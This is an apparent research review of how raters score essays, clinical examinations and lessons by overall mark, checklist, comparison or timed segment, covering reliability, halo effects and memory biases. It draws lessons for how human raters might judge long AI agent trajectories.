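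Training probably reduces these differences in strictness. The raters in Bouwer and colleagues' study had none, and strictness accounted for 35% of the variance in overall marks, compared with 8% each for the checklist and the benchmarks. Han and Huang trained their raters for about 25 minutes per method. Schipolowski and Böhme's raters had about 80 hours of training, and their overall marks were almost equally reliable whether or not strictness counted as error, which suggests that they differed little in strictness. The studies vary in too many other ways to isolate the effect of training, but the pattern would make sense if checklists and examples mainly helped raters who had not yet learned a common standard. Liu's experienced raters had learned to give overall marks by first practising with the separate scales, and they agreed more on the overall marks than on the separate ones.

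The length of the scale affects how often raters agree exactly. In the German study, two raters gave the same overall mark to 57% of texts, but they gave the same answer to a typical yes-or-no question 83% of the time. The single questions were less reliable than the overall scale despite this higher agreement. Jönsson and Balan's two groups used the same six grades, so scale length can't explain the gap between them. But most disagreements were by one grade, so counting adjacent grades as agreement raises the two groups' figures from 66% and 46% to 94% and 90%.

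Raters can also be self-consistent without agreeing with each other. Han and Huang summarise Khaled Barkaoui's experiments comparing overall marks with separate ones. In 2007 four teachers marked 32 compositions and agreed with each other more when they gave overall marks than when they gave separate ones. In 2008 Barkaoui had 31 novice and 29 experienced raters mark 24 essays. They again agreed more on overall marks, but individual raters, especially the novices, were more self-consistent when they gave separate ones. The separate marks also distinguished more finely between writers. In a later study, 25 raters thought aloud as they marked 12 essays, and the type of scale affected how they worked more than their experience did.

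In *Measuring Essay Assessment*, Kayapınar (2014) had ten raters mark 44 essays twice by each of three methods, with ten weeks between sessions. The median correlation between a rater's first and second marks was 0.49 for unguided impressions, 0.72 for an analytic scale and 0.85 for a checklist. Under each method, though, one rater's two sets of marks were almost unrelated. Kayapınar calls the checklist holistic, but Bouwer and colleagues call their similar checklist analytic, so a tally of results by label would count the two on opposite sides.

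Separate marks usually take more time. Liu's raters needed 78 minutes to mark 50 compositions on the separate scales and 54 minutes on the overall one. Raters could therefore give 1.44 overall marks in the time one set of separate marks takes. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that would raise the reliability of the overall mark from 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.75 for the separate marks. The earlier figures from Han and Huang's raters suggest that adding a second rater improves reliability more than changing the form of marking, which changed it by only 0.02.

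### What goes into an overall mark

Two methods can be equally reliable and still reward different qualities. In Schipolowski and Böhme's study, after correction for disagreement between raters, the overall mark correlated at 0.92 to 0.98 with ratings of content and style but at only 0.65 to 0.76 with ratings of correct language. The raters were supposed to consider all three, but their overall marks mostly reflected content and style.

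Sarah Freedman tested such influences directly for her 1977 dissertation, using student essays rewritten to be strong or weak in particular respects. According to Haswell and Elliot, strong content raised the average mark by 1.06 points on a four-point scale. Better mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation, raised it by about half a point, and better sentence structure by about a quarter of a point. In an earlier study of essays by 22 Stanford students, Ellen Nold and Freedman found that length alone explained 20% of the variance in overall marks.

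Separate marks make the weight of each criterion visible, but these weights may differ from the ones raters apply on their own. Han and Huang's analytic scale gave 30% to grammar and 20% to content, even though three of the four raters they interviewed said content influenced their overall marks most. Carr found that switching between the two types of scale can change what a test's total score means, so totals from before and after the switch may not be comparable.

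Checklist scores can also depend more on the particular task, which makes them a less general measure of how well a pupil writes. In Bouwer and colleagues' study, 27% of the variance in checklist scores came from pupils doing better on one letter than on the other, compared with 10% for overall marks and 18% for benchmarks. A pupil might remember an item that one letter required, such as the number of points already collected, and forget the equivalent item in the other.

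### Choosing the better of two essays

Judges can also assess whole essays without marking them. In *comparative judgement*, a judge reads two essays and decides which is better. Many judges do this for many pairs, and a statistical model then places all the essays on one scale. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published a law of comparative judgement in 1927. In a common version of the model, the chance that essay A beats essay B depends only on the difference between their qualities, a and b:

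P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If a − b is 1.4, A should win about 80% of the time. A judge's strictness lowers both essays equally, so it doesn't change the difference. The method therefore removes the error that made up 35% of the variance in Bouwer and colleagues' overall marks. It doesn't remove a preference that judges share, such as one for longer essays.

Each choice carries little information, so the reliability has to come from numbers. If an essay wins a typical comparison with probability p, then after n comparisons its estimated quality has an error variance of roughly

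1 / (n × p(1 − p))

If the essays' true qualities have a variance of 2 and the better essay usually wins four times in five, so that p(1 − p) is 0.16, one comparison per essay gives a reliability of 2/(2 + 6.25), or 0.24. Ten comparisons give 0.76 and twenty give 0.86. These figures are slightly too high, because the formula treats the quality of each essay's opponents as known.

If each of forty essays is compared ten times, judges make 200 choices and read each essay ten times. A fair alternative would therefore be to average ten ordinary marks for each essay. In Han and Huang's study, the average of ten overall marks had a reliability of 0.88. Comparative judgement has a clearer advantage when judges can't agree on a standard but can still tell which of two essays is better.

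The choices produce only a ranking, so a programme that needs a pass mark has to set one separately. Benchmarks are a compromise, because the rater compares each text with examples already placed on the scale. With a single rater, benchmark scores were no more reliable than those from the other methods, at 0.64 for the letters about sweets and 0.48 for those about Smurfs. However, 33% of the variance in benchmark scores reflected lasting differences between writers, compared with 23% for overall marks and 28% for the checklist. With four letters per pupil, two raters using benchmarks would reach a generalisability of 0.70, while the other methods would need at least three raters.

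Good examples take work to prepare, so it matters how widely they can be used. Bouwer and colleagues had ten more raters apply the same benchmarks to other letters. Changing the topic made no significant difference. When the genre changed to a letter of advice to another pupil, the pooled reliability of the five raters who used the Smurf benchmarks fell from 0.92 to 0.84. The other group's reliability fell less, and the fall was not statistically significant.

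### From essays to trajectories

The essay experiments apply most directly to a rater who has read a whole episode and must choose what to record. Asking several questions about the expense report would show which qualities the rater found lacking, but there is no good reason to expect the sum of the answers to be much more reliable than one considered verdict. Adding a second rater would probably improve reliability more. If the raters have no common standard, as may often happen with a new kind of agent, example episodes or explicit criteria should make them more similar in strictness.

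Comparative judgement would require a lot of reading for long episodes. If forty agents each took 60 steps to produce an expense report, judges would have to read 24,000 steps to make 200 comparisons, while having two raters mark each episode on its own would require them to read 4,800. Judges must also prefer one of two runs even when both email the draft to the wrong person, so the resulting ranking wouldn't show that both were unacceptable.

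Jönsson and Balan's experiment comes closest to comparing segments with episodes, because their analytic group judged successive pieces of work and then formed an overall view. But the pupils' assignments, unlike an agent's steps, didn't depend on one another. The teachers also combined their grades by judgement, so the result doesn't directly support averaging segment scores.

Length is another obstacle. The German pupils wrote fewer than 100 words on average for most tasks, and Liu's raters took about 65 seconds to give an overall mark. A rater can keep a text of that size in mind. Schipolowski and Böhme leave open whether their findings hold for longer essays, and the findings are even less certain to hold for a trajectory of 60 steps with screenshots and tool results. If length makes overall ratings noisier, that favours segment ratings, as the break-even calculation showed.

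An essay is also finished and self-contained. A misspelling stays in the text and harms nobody, while an agent may undo one mistake and then make another that can't be undone. Each marker could read the whole essay before choosing a mark, even when marking separate qualities. Someone who judges an agent's step 44 as it happens doesn't know how the episode will end. The essay results can't show whether that person would judge more or less accurately than someone reading the finished record.

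Freedman's method transfers to judging agents better than the essay findings do. A researcher could prepare two versions of the same trajectory, one with the misdirected email and one without, and give them to separate groups of raters. The difference between the two groups' ratings would show how much that fault changes an overall mark, a segment mark or a step label.

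## Clinical examinations and classroom lessons scored by checklist, overall rating and timed segment

Medical examiners and lesson observers judge people as they act, so their work is closer to evaluating agents than essay marking is. However, the units they judge only roughly match those of an agent's trajectory. One station of a clinical examination is a short but complete task, so it resembles an episode. A lesson observer who gives scores every 15 or 20 minutes is judging segments. Neither examiners nor observers label every action. The closest thing to a step label is a tick on a checklist of actions that the examiners chose beforehand.

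### Stations, checklists and global ratings

In the traditional clinical examination, two examiners tested each medical student on a few patients, so the result depended heavily on which patients and examiners the student got. In the 1970s teachers in Scotland introduced the *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE), in which all students rotate through the same series of stations. One early version had 16 stations of five minutes each and took 85 minutes. At one station a student might examine a patient's heart while an examiner watched. At the next, the student would answer questions about the findings and could not go back to look for anything missed.

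On an action checklist, the examiner ticks "yes" or "no" for each action. One checklist, for a station on the pulse and heart valves, listed nine actions, such as counting the pulse with a watch and sitting the patient up to listen. A *global rating scale* is for grading broader qualities of the whole performance. Read and colleagues used both on veterinary students. Their checklists had 8 to 40 items per station, and their global scales had six to eight qualities, each graded from 1 to 5. Some qualities grouped related checklist items, while others, such as economy of time and motion, had no counterpart on the checklist. A student who finally ties a suture after several slow attempts can get the same tick as one who ties it quickly, but the examiner can separate them on the global scale.

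A checklist for the expense report might include finding every receipt, using the right exchange rate and checking the total before submission. The agent could pass all three items, because it corrected the rate in time. The checklist would cover the email at step 44 only if whoever wrote the list had foreseen such an email. Someone who labels every step would judge step 44 whether or not anyone expected trouble there, so the clinical findings on checklists don't transfer directly to step labels.

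### What a review of 45 studies found

In 2015 Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues published a systematic review of 45 studies, dating up to February 2013, that had used both checklists and overall ratings to assess health professionals in simulations. All the studies included physicians or physicians in training, and about half concerned surgery. The table gives the pooled reliabilities, with 95% confidence intervals and the number of studies behind each.

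| Consistency of scores | Global ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.78 (0.71–0.83; 23 studies) | 0.81 (0.75–0.85; 21 studies) |
| Between items on the scale | 0.92 (0.84–0.95; 6 studies) | 0.66 (0–0.84; 4 studies) |
| Between stations | 0.80 (0.73–0.85; 10 studies) | 0.69 (0.56–0.77; 10 studies) |

Raters agreed about equally well whether they used a checklist or an overall rating. The figures for consistency between items rest on few studies, and an examiner who grades every quality from one general impression would also produce a high value. The difference in consistency between stations matters more in practice, although the intervals overlap. If the examinations were otherwise alike, raising reliability from 0.69 to 0.80 would take about 1.8 times as many stations by the Spearman–Brown formula, so a ten-station checklist examination would need eighteen.

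Across 16 studies, checklist scores and global ratings had a pooled correlation of 0.76 (0.69–0.81). Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from disagreement between raters. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities, which gives 0.76 / √(0.78 × 0.81), or 0.96. At that correlation, the scales would rank people almost identically. But the correction is valid only if the errors on the two scales are independent. When the same examiner fills in both scales, the same misjudgements affect both scores and make the corrected figure too high.

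Later studies with a single examiner per station have this weakness. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023) found a correlation of 0.86 between the two kinds of rating for 71 final-year students. The examiners had to enter their broad ratings before adding up the ticks, but they had just filled in the checklist. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) compared the two scales at 20 stations taken by 93 students. The shared variance ranged from 35% at one physical-examination station to 87% at a station on managing a patient's treatment, equivalent to correlations of 0.59 and 0.93. Even among the five history-taking stations, it ranged from 40% to 85%. An average correlation is therefore a poor guide to whether one scale can replace the other for a particular task.

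### Agreement on one task and performance on the next

Raters can agree about a checklist because its items describe visible actions, such as bandaging a horse's leg in the right order. But each station has a different checklist, and a student who knows how to bandage may not know how to put on a surgical gown. As with the Californian science tasks, two raters could agree closely at both stations even if students' scores at the first were a poor guide to their scores at the second. Global scales rate similar qualities at every station, so they reflect what a student does well or badly across tasks.

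The variances that Read and colleagues published make it possible to separate the two things. Agreement between two raters at one station depends on how much they differ about the same performance. Carry-over, the correlation between students' levels at two stations once rater error has gone, is

carry-over = σ²(student) / (σ²(student) + σ²(student × station))

| Raters | Measure | Checklist | Global ratings |
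|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | Agreement at one station | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Inexperienced | Carry-over between stations | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Experienced | Agreement at one station | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Experienced | Carry-over between stations | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The inexperienced raters agreed equally well on both scales, yet their checklist scores carried over much less. With only 12 students, the exact values are uncertain. Every rater also completed the checklist first, which may have sharpened their global ratings.

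In *Abdominal ultrasound performance assessment*, Schneider, Stricker and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by putting two assessors at each station, one for each scale. Eighty medical students took six stations each. Both scales covered the same five areas, such as handling the probe and explaining the image, but the task-specific scale gave precise instructions for each task, while the general scale gave only brief, broad prompts. The general scale had a generalisability of 0.53 and the task-specific one 0.47. To reach 0.65, an examination would need ten stations with the general scale and thirteen with the task-specific one. The general scale's advantage is modest, and neither scale was a yes-or-no checklist, but the result is consistent with the review.

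Scores that carry over better from one station to the next are not always more useful. A scale that measured only how confident students looked might carry over well, while the checklist picked up gaps in their knowledge of particular tasks. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can handle expense reports may care more about such gaps than about the agent's general manner of working.

Checklists also make it harder to set a common pass mark, because some lists are much easier to complete than others. In the veterinary study, differences between stations accounted for 42% of the variance in experienced raters' checklist scores and 10% in their global ratings. Average checklist scores ranged from 60% at one station to 91% at another, which matters for a fixed pass mark but not for a ranking. Espada-Salgado, Ramirez-Mora and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 studies from dentistry, where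 checklists and global ratings are still the most commonly reported tools, in *Assessment architecture, scoring, and evidence of quality in objective structured clinical examinations*. One of those studies estimated that about 12 stations were enough to rank students, but that pass-or-fail decisions needed 17.

Eight ratings per student can come from eight stations with one rater each or from four stations with two. For experienced raters' global scores, Read and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.81 for the first plan and 0.79 for the second, compared with 0.69 for four stations with one rater each. For inexperienced raters, the estimates were 0.64, 0.60 and 0.50, in the same order. If the same held for agents, and they were cheap to run, judging more episodes once would be slightly better than judging fewer episodes twice.

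### Experts who skip steps

The best-known objection to checklists is that they fail to capture expertise. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared family physicians with residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, and with medical students on hospital placements. According to Mahmoud, the experienced physicians scored lower than both other groups on the checklists but higher on the global ratings. The usual explanation is that a beginner asks every question on the standard list, while an expert follows up the answers that matter and skips the rest, losing a tick for each skipped question. A checklist could similarly underrate an AI agent that solves a task by a short route.

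Wood and Pugh pointed out in 2019 that the belief that global ratings distinguish levels of training better than checklists rested mainly on a single study with two psychiatry stations. They tested it again with first- to fourth-year internal medicine residents, using 27 stations from three examinations. Only one station showed a rise with training in global ratings but not in checklist scores, while 13 showed equal rises in both. Ilgen and colleagues also found checklists better at distinguishing levels of training than earlier work had suggested, though they still thought global ratings might capture subtler elements of expertise.

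These results weaken the objection but don't fully refute it, because Wood and Pugh's most senior participants were still in training, whereas the surprising scores in the 1999 study came from practising physicians. Checklist scores could rise throughout training and fall afterwards. Johnston, Sawyer and colleagues (2022) observed something like this in *Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation*, in which 23 people placed a breathing tube in a model of a newborn. Those who had never done it successfully on a patient averaged 6.3 out of 18 on the checklist. The average rose to 10.0 for people with up to 29 successes and 13.8 for people with 30 to 100, then fell to 10.5 for the most experienced.

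The checklist may still have been fair to the veterans. The same raters' global assessments correlated with it at 0.85, so they probably gave the veterans little credit overall that the checklist withheld. Some of the 22 items concerned preparation, and a step that an expert has stopped bothering with may be a precaution. Unfairness to experts is a stronger objection to checklists for interviews, where omitting a question often does no harm, than for procedures in which most steps prevent some harm. An agent can save time by skipping a redundant search, but it takes a risk if it doesn't check who will receive an email.

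The choice of scale can also change the behaviour it measures. Mahmoud describes an experiment by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions and did better on the checklist. Students who expected global ratings asked more open questions, paid more attention to their relationship with the patient, and did better on the ratings. Similarly, an agent trained on a list of expected actions is likely to perform them whether or not the task needs them.

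### High scores despite serious errors

Checklists can also give too much credit. Ma (2014), in *Assessment of Technical Competence for Central Venous Catheterization*, studied trainees inserting a tube into a large vein in a simulation. Raters used a global scale and two checklists, of 10 and 21 items. A checklist score below 80% was a strong sign of incompetence, but a higher score was only weak evidence of competence. Eleven trainees, about a third of the total, scored above 80% on both checklists even though they had made serious errors and the global ratings marked them as incompetent.

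The global ratings reflected two separate qualities, technical ability and safety. Checklist scores correlated moderately with technical ability, at 0.49 for the shorter list and 0.43 for one twice as long. Neither list's scores clearly tracked safety, with correlations of −0.17 and −0.13 that were indistinguishable from zero in the small sample.

Ma, Desy and colleagues (2020) warn in *Consensus-Based Expert Development of Critical Items* that completing many trivial items can hide one serious error. One response is to mark certain items as critical. Homer, Fuller and colleagues, in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, describe a broader move from yes-or-no lists towards key features and grouped items, which can carry different weights. Such a list is partway to a global scale. Weights can't help with an error that no item describes, so an examiner's overall judgement, or a label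 on every step, has an advantage there.

### When raters disagree about a checklist

Raters can disagree even when items describe actions. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (2014), Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues studied 144 Dutch residents at the end of a two-week course. Each resident treated one simulated patient for 15 minutes. Raters recorded whether critical decisions, such as giving oxygen, were correct and timely. They also graded nine competencies and gave an overall mark out of ten.

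The agreement figures come from 22 of the residents, whose videos eight raters scored independently. For a single rater, reliability was 0.30 for the correctness of decisions and 0.39 for their timing, compared with 0.50 for the global mark. It was 0.49 for the six clinical competencies but only 0.27 for the three communication items, so asking about broader qualities didn't ensure agreement either. The raters included surgeons, anaesthetists and emergency physicians. They told the researchers afterwards that they had disagreed about which checklist items were relevant, and a detailed list gave them more items to disagree about.

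The evidence from Dankbaar and colleagues is too narrow to support their conclusion that global scales should generally replace checklists. The filmed residents came from two of the course's four cases, on which checklist scores in the live examination averaged 92% and 96%. Scores on a third case averaged 40% and varied widely, but the reliability analysis did not include that case. There were so few real differences among the filmed residents that low reliability was likely, which may explain much of the gap between 0.30 and the pooled value of 0.81 in the 2015 review.

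The estimates of how many raters an examination would need are also uncertain. The paper estimates that a reliability of 0.80 would require 13 raters for correctness, 5 for timing and 4 for a global mark, but applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the single-rater figures gives 10, 7 and 4. By either calculation, the checklist needs more raters than the global mark. The actual examination used one rater.

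Raters were also stricter when they worked from video. Live raters gave the 22 residents 93% on the checklist and a global mark of 7.3, while video raters gave the same residents 82% and 6.9. Dankbaar and colleagues suggest that a camera may miss subtle checks, or that distance from the candidate may make a rater more objective. For similar reasons, people who read an agent's finished trajectory may differ in strictness from people who watch it work.

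A longer checklist doesn't seem to make raters much less accurate, at least over a short performance. Hurley, Giffin and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability*, had 57 emergency physicians and senior residents watch four ten-minute videos and complete checklists of either 20 or 40 items. On the 20 items common to both, observers matched an expert panel 85.6% of the time with the short list and 84.5% with the long one. The extra items did not improve agreement between observers. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between list lengths, ranging on the short lists from 72% for a patient with vertigo to 93% for one with knee pain. Completing 40 items about a ten-minute video is still much less work than labelling one desktop task in *OSWorld-Pro*, which took annotators hours.

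### Lessons scored in timed segments

Research on teaching is more relevant to judging by segment, because lesson observers often divide a continuous lesson into timed segments. With the *Classroom Assessment Scoring System* (CLASS), an observer watches for about 15 to 20 minutes, rates qualities such as the emotional climate and the feedback to pupils on a seven-point scale, and then begins a new cycle. The final score is the average across cycles.

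Andrew Mashburn and colleagues tested such procedures in a 2014 experiment. Raters scored 40-minute videos of secondary-school lessons, and the researchers varied the length of the segments being scored and the order in which raters saw them. Scores were most reliable and valid when raters watched two 20-minute segments in random order. The researchers suggest that 20 minutes may be long enough to see the qualities being scored. Random order may help because it limits how much one segment's score affects the next and spreads out any gradual change in a rater's strictness.

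More segments from the same lesson can't make up for seeing too few lessons. Suppose the variance is 1 between teachers, 0.5 between one teacher's lessons and 0.5 between segments of a lesson, with no rater error. Two segments from one lesson then measure the teacher with a reliability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 0.57. Two more segments from that lesson raise it to 0.62, while two segments from a second lesson raise it to 0.73. Heather Hill, Charalambos Charalambous and Matthew Kraft argued in *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough* (2012) that an observation system has to specify the number of lessons and raters as well as the scoring instrument, and they used generalizability theory to work this out for a measure of mathematics teaching.

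The *Measures of Effective Teaching* project, a large American study funded by the Gates Foundation, compared how much another lesson and another observer improve the reliability of teachers' scores. Andrew Ho and Thomas Kane reported the results in 2013, using videos of 67 Florida teachers scored by 129 school administrators and other observers. One lesson scored by one administrator had a reliability of 0.51. Adding a second lesson raised it to 0.58 when the same administrator scored both, and to 0.67 when a different administrator from the school scored the second.

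If the errors in the two scores had been independent, the Spearman–Brown formula would have given a reliability of 0.68, so a second observer brought almost all of the possible gain. When the same observer gave both scores, the ratio of error to true variance fell from 0.96 to 0.72. Independent errors would have halved the ratio, so a drop of only a quarter implies that about half of the error was common to both scores. That share is larger than in any of the writing studies and above the 40% break-even point in the earlier six-segment example. With half the error shared, six segment ratings by one person in that example would have a reliability of about 0.46, slightly below the 0.50 of a single overall rating.

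Ho and Kane found that scores based on 15 minutes of a lesson were about 60% as reliable as scores based on a full lesson, for less than a third of the watching time. If that ratio applied to the 0.51 above, one 15-minute observation would have a reliability of about 0.31, and three by different people would reach about 0.57. Three short observations by different people would then be somewhat more reliable than one person watching the whole lesson, for roughly the same total watching time.

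Such savings depend on the quality being visible in most parts of the performance. A teacher's warmth towards pupils may show in any 15 minutes, but an agent's misdirected email appears in only one segment. Rating segments in random order is also harder with agents. A rater can follow 20 minutes of a lesson without having seen the rest, but someone given only steps 41 to 50 of the expense report may not know who was allowed to see the draft.

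## How one judgement colours another

Random order may have helped Mashburn's lesson raters because it kept the score for one segment from affecting the next. When one person gives several scores to the same run, those scores can share errors that averaging doesn't remove. The remedy depends on the cause. A rater may carry one impression across several criteria, remember some parts of a long episode better than others, or already know how the episode ended.

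### True and illusory halo

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. In a 1915 study, ratings of the same people's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability had correlated highly and to much the same degree. Thorndike concluded that judges thought of a person as generally rather good or rather inferior and let that feeling colour every rating. *Procedures in employment psychology* gives another of Thorndike's examples, in which one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets on separate qualities correlated at 0.51 to 0.64.

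Some of that correlation may have been real. An agent that plans well probably also wastes fewer steps, so a careful rater will often give similar scores for planning and efficiency. Researchers call this real similarity *true halo* and the similarity that the rater adds *illusory halo*. According to Eckes and Jin (2022), who follow a 1990 classification by Sebastiano Fisicaro and Charles Lance, illusory halo can arise in three ways. The rater may judge every quality from a general impression, let one striking feature dominate, or fail to tell the qualities apart. For example, someone rating the expense report might give high marks for accuracy because the agent's messages are clearly written.

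The correlation between two sets of scores can't separate true from illusory halo. Suppose two qualities each have a true variance of 1 and the ratings of each have an error variance of 1. The correlation between the ratings is then

(true correlation + shared part of the error variance) / 2

The ratings correlate at 0.5 if the qualities truly correlate at 0.8 and 0.2 of the error is shared, or if the qualities correlate at 0.2 and 0.8 of the error is shared. In the first case, the ratings are less strongly correlated than the qualities, even though the rater has added some halo. Several studies found such "negative halo". *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalysed two of them, and the results supported the explanation that inaccurate ratings can hide a real halo effect.

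*Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* tested the link with sets of videotaped performances that varied widely in true halo, which is how closely the true qualities went together. Only extreme differences in true halo reliably changed the correlations between the ratings. So an evaluator who finds that planning and efficiency scores are more closely related for one agent than for another learns little about whether the same is true of the agents' actual planning and efficiency.

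By the early 1990s some researchers doubted that halo measures were worth using. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, pointed out that halo had no agreed definition. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) called for a moratorium on halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, because they still mixed true halo with illusory halo.

Halo also doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of the rater. *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992), a laboratory study, found that a rater's halo on one occasion barely predicted it on another when the behaviour being rated changed (0.20) or when both the people and their behaviour changed (0.18). This is a problem for statistical corrections that sort raters into types. The model in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects* correctly identified "halo raters" in simulations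 when they had rated enough people. But if halo depends on the material, a rater the model classifies as normal on spreadsheet tasks may need checking again on email tasks.

### Measuring halo by what a model leaves unexplained

A more refined approach removes the part of each score that the quality of the work should explain. A statistical model predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the rater's strictness and the criterion's difficulty. The researcher subtracts the prediction from the actual score and correlates the remainders, or *residuals*, across criteria. If a rater scores an essay higher than predicted on both ideas and grammar, one impression may have influenced both scores.

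The result depends heavily on which raters the statistical model includes. Sunkavalli calculated residual correlations for trained human raters of two sets of English essays. With only the humans in the model, the correlations were between 0.00 and 0.07 for the first set and 0.26 for the second. When Sunkavalli fitted a single model to the humans and eleven language models together, the same people's correlations rose to 0.36 and 0.47 for the first set and to 0.53 and 0.59 for the second.

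A likely reason is that each rater's own scores are used to estimate an essay's quality. With only two raters, much of a rater's mistaken impression of an essay goes into that estimate and is therefore removed from the residuals. Suppose raters score five criteria, each score has a random error variance of 1, and each rater's impression of the essay adds a shared error with a variance of 0.5 to all five scores. A rater's errors on any two criteria then correlate at 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If the estimate of quality is the average of all the scores, the residuals correlate at only 0.13 with two raters but at 0.31 with thirteen.

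The larger model isn't necessarily more accurate, though. If both humans notice a strength that all the language models miss, the humans' scores will be higher than predicted on every criterion, and the method will count their better judgement as halo.

This dependence reversed one of Sunkavalli's own comparisons. The planned analysis suggested that language models showed at least as much halo as trained humans, but it compared them on different essays and different criteria. When Sunkavalli fitted one statistical model to everyone's scores for the same essays, no language model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved. For agents, comparing halo in step labels and segment labels would mean little if the two figures came from separate groups of raters and separate statistical models.

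Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, compare each writer's score for a quality with that writer's own average, rather than correlating scores across writers. They used 140 essays that trained raters had scored first overall and then for ten separate qualities, so the overall impression could easily influence the later scores. When they asked language models only for an overall score, it still correlated strongly with the reference scores for particular qualities. A judge can therefore appear good at rating logic without assessing it. In comparisons within each writer, the models tended to be better than a single human rater at finding relative weaknesses, while the humans were better at finding relative strengths. For the expense report, the same test would be whether the rater recognised discretion as the run's weakest quality.

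### Changing the scoring guide or the raters

The design of a scoring guide can produce what looks like a halo effect. In a state writing test in Western Australia, raters gave each pupil's story nine scores, most of them on a scale from 0 to 7. The pupils' total scores had three peaks, near 9, 18 and 27, because many stories received nearly all ones, all twos or all threes. The same pupils' reading and mathematics scores had no such peaks. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, describe a series of attempts to find the cause.

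The researchers first gave each criterion to a different rater, so that nine people scored each story without knowing one another's scores. With 27 raters and 632 stories, the pattern persisted. They then rewrote descriptions that overlapped. Under the original guide, a story with "a beginning and a complication" almost automatically contained "two or more connected ideas" and so earned a similar score for organisation. Removing such overlaps reduced the pattern only modestly.

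Finally, a team studied about 100 stories to see how many levels it could distinguish on each criterion. The new guide had seven levels for vocabulary but only three for paragraphing. The three peaks had appeared five years in a row, but they were absent for the next three years under the new guide. The new scores also correlated at 0.92 with a ranking based on choices between pairs of stories.

This is good evidence that the old guide distorted the scores, but weaker evidence that raters began to judge each quality separately. The new guide changed some of the criteria as well as the number of levels. The peaks would also blur if raters still relied on one impression, because they would have to convert it to scales of different lengths. The internal consistency of the scores fell only from about 0.96 to 0.94. The Spearman–Brown formula implies that the average correlation between criteria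 dropped from about 0.73 to 0.61, and part of that drop may have come from leaving out an older year group.

Humphry and Heldsinger conclude from the separate-rater trial that a general impression was not the main cause. That may go too far, because a rater who scores only vocabulary still reads the whole story. Nine raters can form much the same impression of it, and that impression can then influence all nine scores. Using separate raters keeps one person's scores from influencing each other, but it doesn't remove an impression that all the raters share. Likewise, six people who each rate one segment of the expense report may all be too generous if they know that the final report was correct.

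A later study, *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores* (2015), did find that separate raters made a difference. It compared six groups of raters who scored the same essays. Four groups each scored a single criterion, a fifth scored several, and the sixth gave an overall score. The study found evidence of illusory halo when one rater gave several scores, but its analysis could distinguish at most two underlying qualities. Using a separate rater for each of four criteria may therefore remove some halo without producing four distinct pieces of information.

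Language models can score each criterion in a separate call, without seeing their earlier scores. In Sunkavalli's test on 125 essays, this reduced the median residual correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 and helped five of the six models, but it required five calls per essay instead of one. A human rater could similarly score every run on one quality before starting on the next, though the rater would still remember some of the runs. The order of the criteria may also matter, since *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* cites an analysis in which order influenced halo.

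Evidence on successive pieces of work is more relevant to segments. *Assessing the Size of Halo-effects in Performance-Based Tests* (Bechger, Maris and Hsiao, 2007) studied a Dutch speaking exam in which candidates responded aloud to a series of practical situations. Two raters independently scored all of each candidate's recordings. The researchers then split the assignments randomly into two halves and compared the scores. The scores for the two halves correlated at 0.855 when the same rater scored both, and at 0.715 when different raters did. The assignments were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came from having the same rater score both halves.

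For the full examination, those correlations correspond to reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.83. Bechger and colleagues express the gap as the number of times longer the examination would have to be for the lower reliability to reach the higher one:

k = R(same) × (1 − R(different)) / [R(different) × (1 − R(same))]

Here k was 2.36, so anyone who relied on one rater's consistency would have thought the examination as reliable as an examination more than twice its length.

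In a pilot with 50 of the candidates, the researchers randomly assigned a different pair of raters to each of a candidate's assignments. The two reliabilities became almost equal, at 0.89 and 0.90, and k fell to 0.96. The design ensured this, because no rater could carry an impression from one assignment to the next. More usefully, the reliability between different raters rose from 0.83 to 0.90, about as much as it would if the examination were 1.7 times as long. Some of that rise may reflect extra effort, since the raters knew they were in a pilot. The method, like putting lesson segments in random order, would be harder to use with an agent's run.

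### What raters remember of a long episode

An overall rating also depends on what the rater remembers. According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its final moments. A related finding, *duration neglect*, is that the length of the experience has little effect on the judgement.

In 1993, Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman showed people short, plotless film clips that were either pleasant or unpleasant. As *From Experience to Memory* describes, viewers moved a slider to report how they felt from moment to moment, then rated each clip as a whole. A weighted average of the peak and final slider ratings predicted the overall ratings best.

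In another experiment from that year, people put a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a second trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* explains that they then chose which trial to repeat. About two thirds chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman later found a similar pattern in colonoscopy patients. The procedures lasted between 4 and 67 minutes, but their length was almost unrelated to how much pain patients remembered.

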